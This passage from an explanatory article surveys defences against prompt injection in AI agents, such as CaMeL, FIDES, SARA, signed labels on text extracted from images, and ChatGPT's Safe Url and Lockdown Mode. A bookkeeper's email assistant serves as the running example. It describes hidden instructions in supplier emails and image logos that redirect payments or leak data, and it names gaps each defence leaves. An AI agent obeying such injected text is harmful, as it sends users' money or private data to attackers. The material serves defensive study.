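Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent. In their figures, the gap is 8 percentage points, and the basic agent has the same checks. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 points lower on average than an unprotected agent's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage over the basic agent doubled to 16 points, so better models recover some of that loss.

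Two choices in the test limit what it shows. The researchers left out the forced yes-or-no answers, so the results don't measure how much those help. They also labelled a field as untrusted if an AgentDojo attack used it. A firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust more fields or risk missing one.

Another reply to the objection is to allow exceptions but make them visible. In LLMbda, a program can "endorse" an untrusted value, which lets it count as trusted. The planner writes these endorsements before the agent reads any outside text, so an attacker can't add one later, and a reviewer can find them in the program. Randori also first runs each program on made-up data, so it can correct mistakes without using untrusted error messages. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL.

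Removing endorsements lowered Randori's score from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5, so endorsements do recover useful work. But they also allowed the two successful attacks, and nothing prevents a planner from endorsing too much.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a different answer, a system called SARA. The agent reads everything and may get ideas from what it reads, but software checks each proposed action before it takes effect. SARA keeps three records:

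- what the user's request permits, including the kinds of action and who or what they may affect
- every action and argument that outside text has urged on the agent
- the earlier tool calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded

Once outside text has urged an action, a tool call with real effects must serve the user's goal, follow from earlier permitted steps, and have a legitimate basis for each argument. For example, an address in an email signature is ordinary data, but the same address counts as urged by outside text if the email asks for a report to be forwarded there.

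If the supplier's email asks for payment to account 9021, SARA should record that the email proposed this account. If the assistant then saves the number in a note and finds it there a week later, SARA doesn't count the note as support, so a claim can't gain credibility by passing through the assistant's memory.

In the same four comparisons as CaMeL, between 0.06 and 0.63 percent of attacks on SARA succeeded. SARA lowered the agent's task completion rate by 6 to 12 percentage points compared with no defence, while CaMeL lowered it by 16 to 40 points. With GPT-4o-mini, SARA roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent read. Removing the test on arguments let 2.5 percent of attacks through on AgentDojo and 2.7 percent on AgentDyn. Removing the record of successful calls lowered task completion under attack by 10 and 13 points, because the agent could no longer justify using information it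 had legitimately looked up.

SARA's weakness is that it relies on semantic judgments about what the request permits and what actions a text encourages. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore describes SARA as a runtime control, not a formal guarantee. The researchers used four fixed styles of attack, and an attacker who targeted SARA's own judgments might succeed more often. They also exclude cases where a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contains.

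A firm can use different methods for different tasks. It could let a flexible agent sort the bookkeeper's inbox, and require strict source checks only for the few tools that move money or change supplier records. The assistant would then sometimes stop before a payment, which is a much smaller nuisance than being unable to read the mail.

### Invoices that arrive as images

Many invoices are scans, so an assistant needs a tool to extract their text. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, studied instructions hidden in images, such as the logo in an email signature. A filter that reads only text misses these instructions because they don't become text until a tool extracts them. Other agents may then treat the tool's output as the system's own work.

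One proposal is "decode-time provenance binding", where decoding means extracting text from an image or another format, not generating tokens with a language model. The software that connects agents to tools labels the text as untrusted as soon as the extraction tool returns it, and signs the label with a key that no agent holds. The software also keeps its own list of untrusted items that have entered each agent's working context, so a compromised agent can't get an action approved by presenting a genuine trusted label from an unrelated file.

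In a small test with 24 hidden instructions, all the attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 got past a keyword filter, and none got past the signed labels. Ordinary taint tracking also stopped all 24 within a single system. The signature mattered when a label had to pass through an untrustworthy agent to reach another system. The method depends on a complete list of extraction tools, and when the researchers left one off, the attack through that tool succeeded.

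The researchers also tried three legitimate tasks, including a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The software blocked that payment until an audited step marked that one number as trusted, after which all three tasks succeeded. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often such blocks would occur in an office. The audited step records only that a person or policy cleared the number, so a bookkeeper who cleared a fraudulent account number after a glance at the scan could still send money to a criminal.

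### Sources, sinks and Lockdown Mode

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI therefore combines training with limits on what ChatGPT can do if the model is misled. It analyses attacks in terms of sources, which give an attacker a way to influence the system, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. In the bookkeeper's case, the email is a source and the payment tool is a sink. An attacker needs both, so a company that can't make every email safe can still guard the payment tool.

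One of OpenAI's guards, Safe Url, looks for cases where ChatGPT would send a third party information it learned in the conversation. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says in its account of link safety that the safeguard aims to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but the page at that address may still mislead the agent or the user.

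Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, blocks more of the sinks at once. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off deep research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. Users can still upload files. OpenAI announced the setting on 13 February 2026, together with "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026).

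These limits make it much harder for a hidden instruction to send data out, but they don't keep the instruction from reaching the model. OpenAI gives the example of an uploaded file that causes a wrong answer. The setting also doesn't change network access in Codex. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so data can still leave through a mail app if an administrator leaves it able to send messages.

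### What the user approves

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved under what conditions measures like these prevent leaks. He compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. This permits a calendar assistant to tell people when its owner is free, since that is its job. The definition covers only leaks, so it wouldn't count a redirected payment as a security failure.

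Dongol shows that timing matters when software takes tools away from an agent. If, before the agent first reads outside text, the software withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives them back, the instruction can't add a leak through a single call. If the software waits until afterwards, the instruction can act before the tools are withdrawn. The drawback of withdrawing tools is that an assistant without its mail tool can't answer the email it has just read.

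User approval avoids this problem, but the software needs to record exactly what the user approved. If a bookkeeper approves a reply to a supplier and the software records only that the assistant may send one message, a hidden instruction can make the assistant use that permission to send private data first. The bookkeeper's reply then fails because the permission has been used up. If the software ties the approval to the exact message and recipient, it blocks the injected message, which doesn't match. Dongol found one small remaining leak. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the message goes out a step early, and someone timing the replies could notice.

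For a payment, the bookkeeper should likewise approve a particular amount and account. She may still approve the wrong account, because a number beside a familiar supplier's name looks normal, especially after many routine confirmations. CaMeL's labels could make the confirmation request more useful. The interpreter already has the information needed for a message such as "This number comes from today's email and differs from the one on record", which would give her a reason to stop.

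| Measure | Harm it can stop | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A stranger's text adds an action or supplies a forbidden argument | A permitted source gives a false value |
| FIDES | Untrusted text leads to a consequential action | A false answer to a question the planner may act on |
| SARA | Outside text extends what the user authorised | Mistaken judgments about what the user meant |
| Signed labels on extracted text | A hidden instruction triggers a critical tool | A missing extraction tool, or a wrongly cleared value |
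| Safe Url | Data leaves quietly through a web address | A misleading page |
| Lockdown Mode | Data leaves through many of ChatGPT's connections | Wrong answers, and leaks through apps still enabled |
| Approval of the exact action | An action that the user recognises as wrong | A fraud that looks routine |

None of these measures reliably prevents a false summary. In CaMeL and FIDES, the quarantined model reads the supplier's email, and an instruction in the email can change what the model reports. Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could make the summary empty, and the agent would still send it, because the user chose both the action and the recipient. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of an outsider's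 email.
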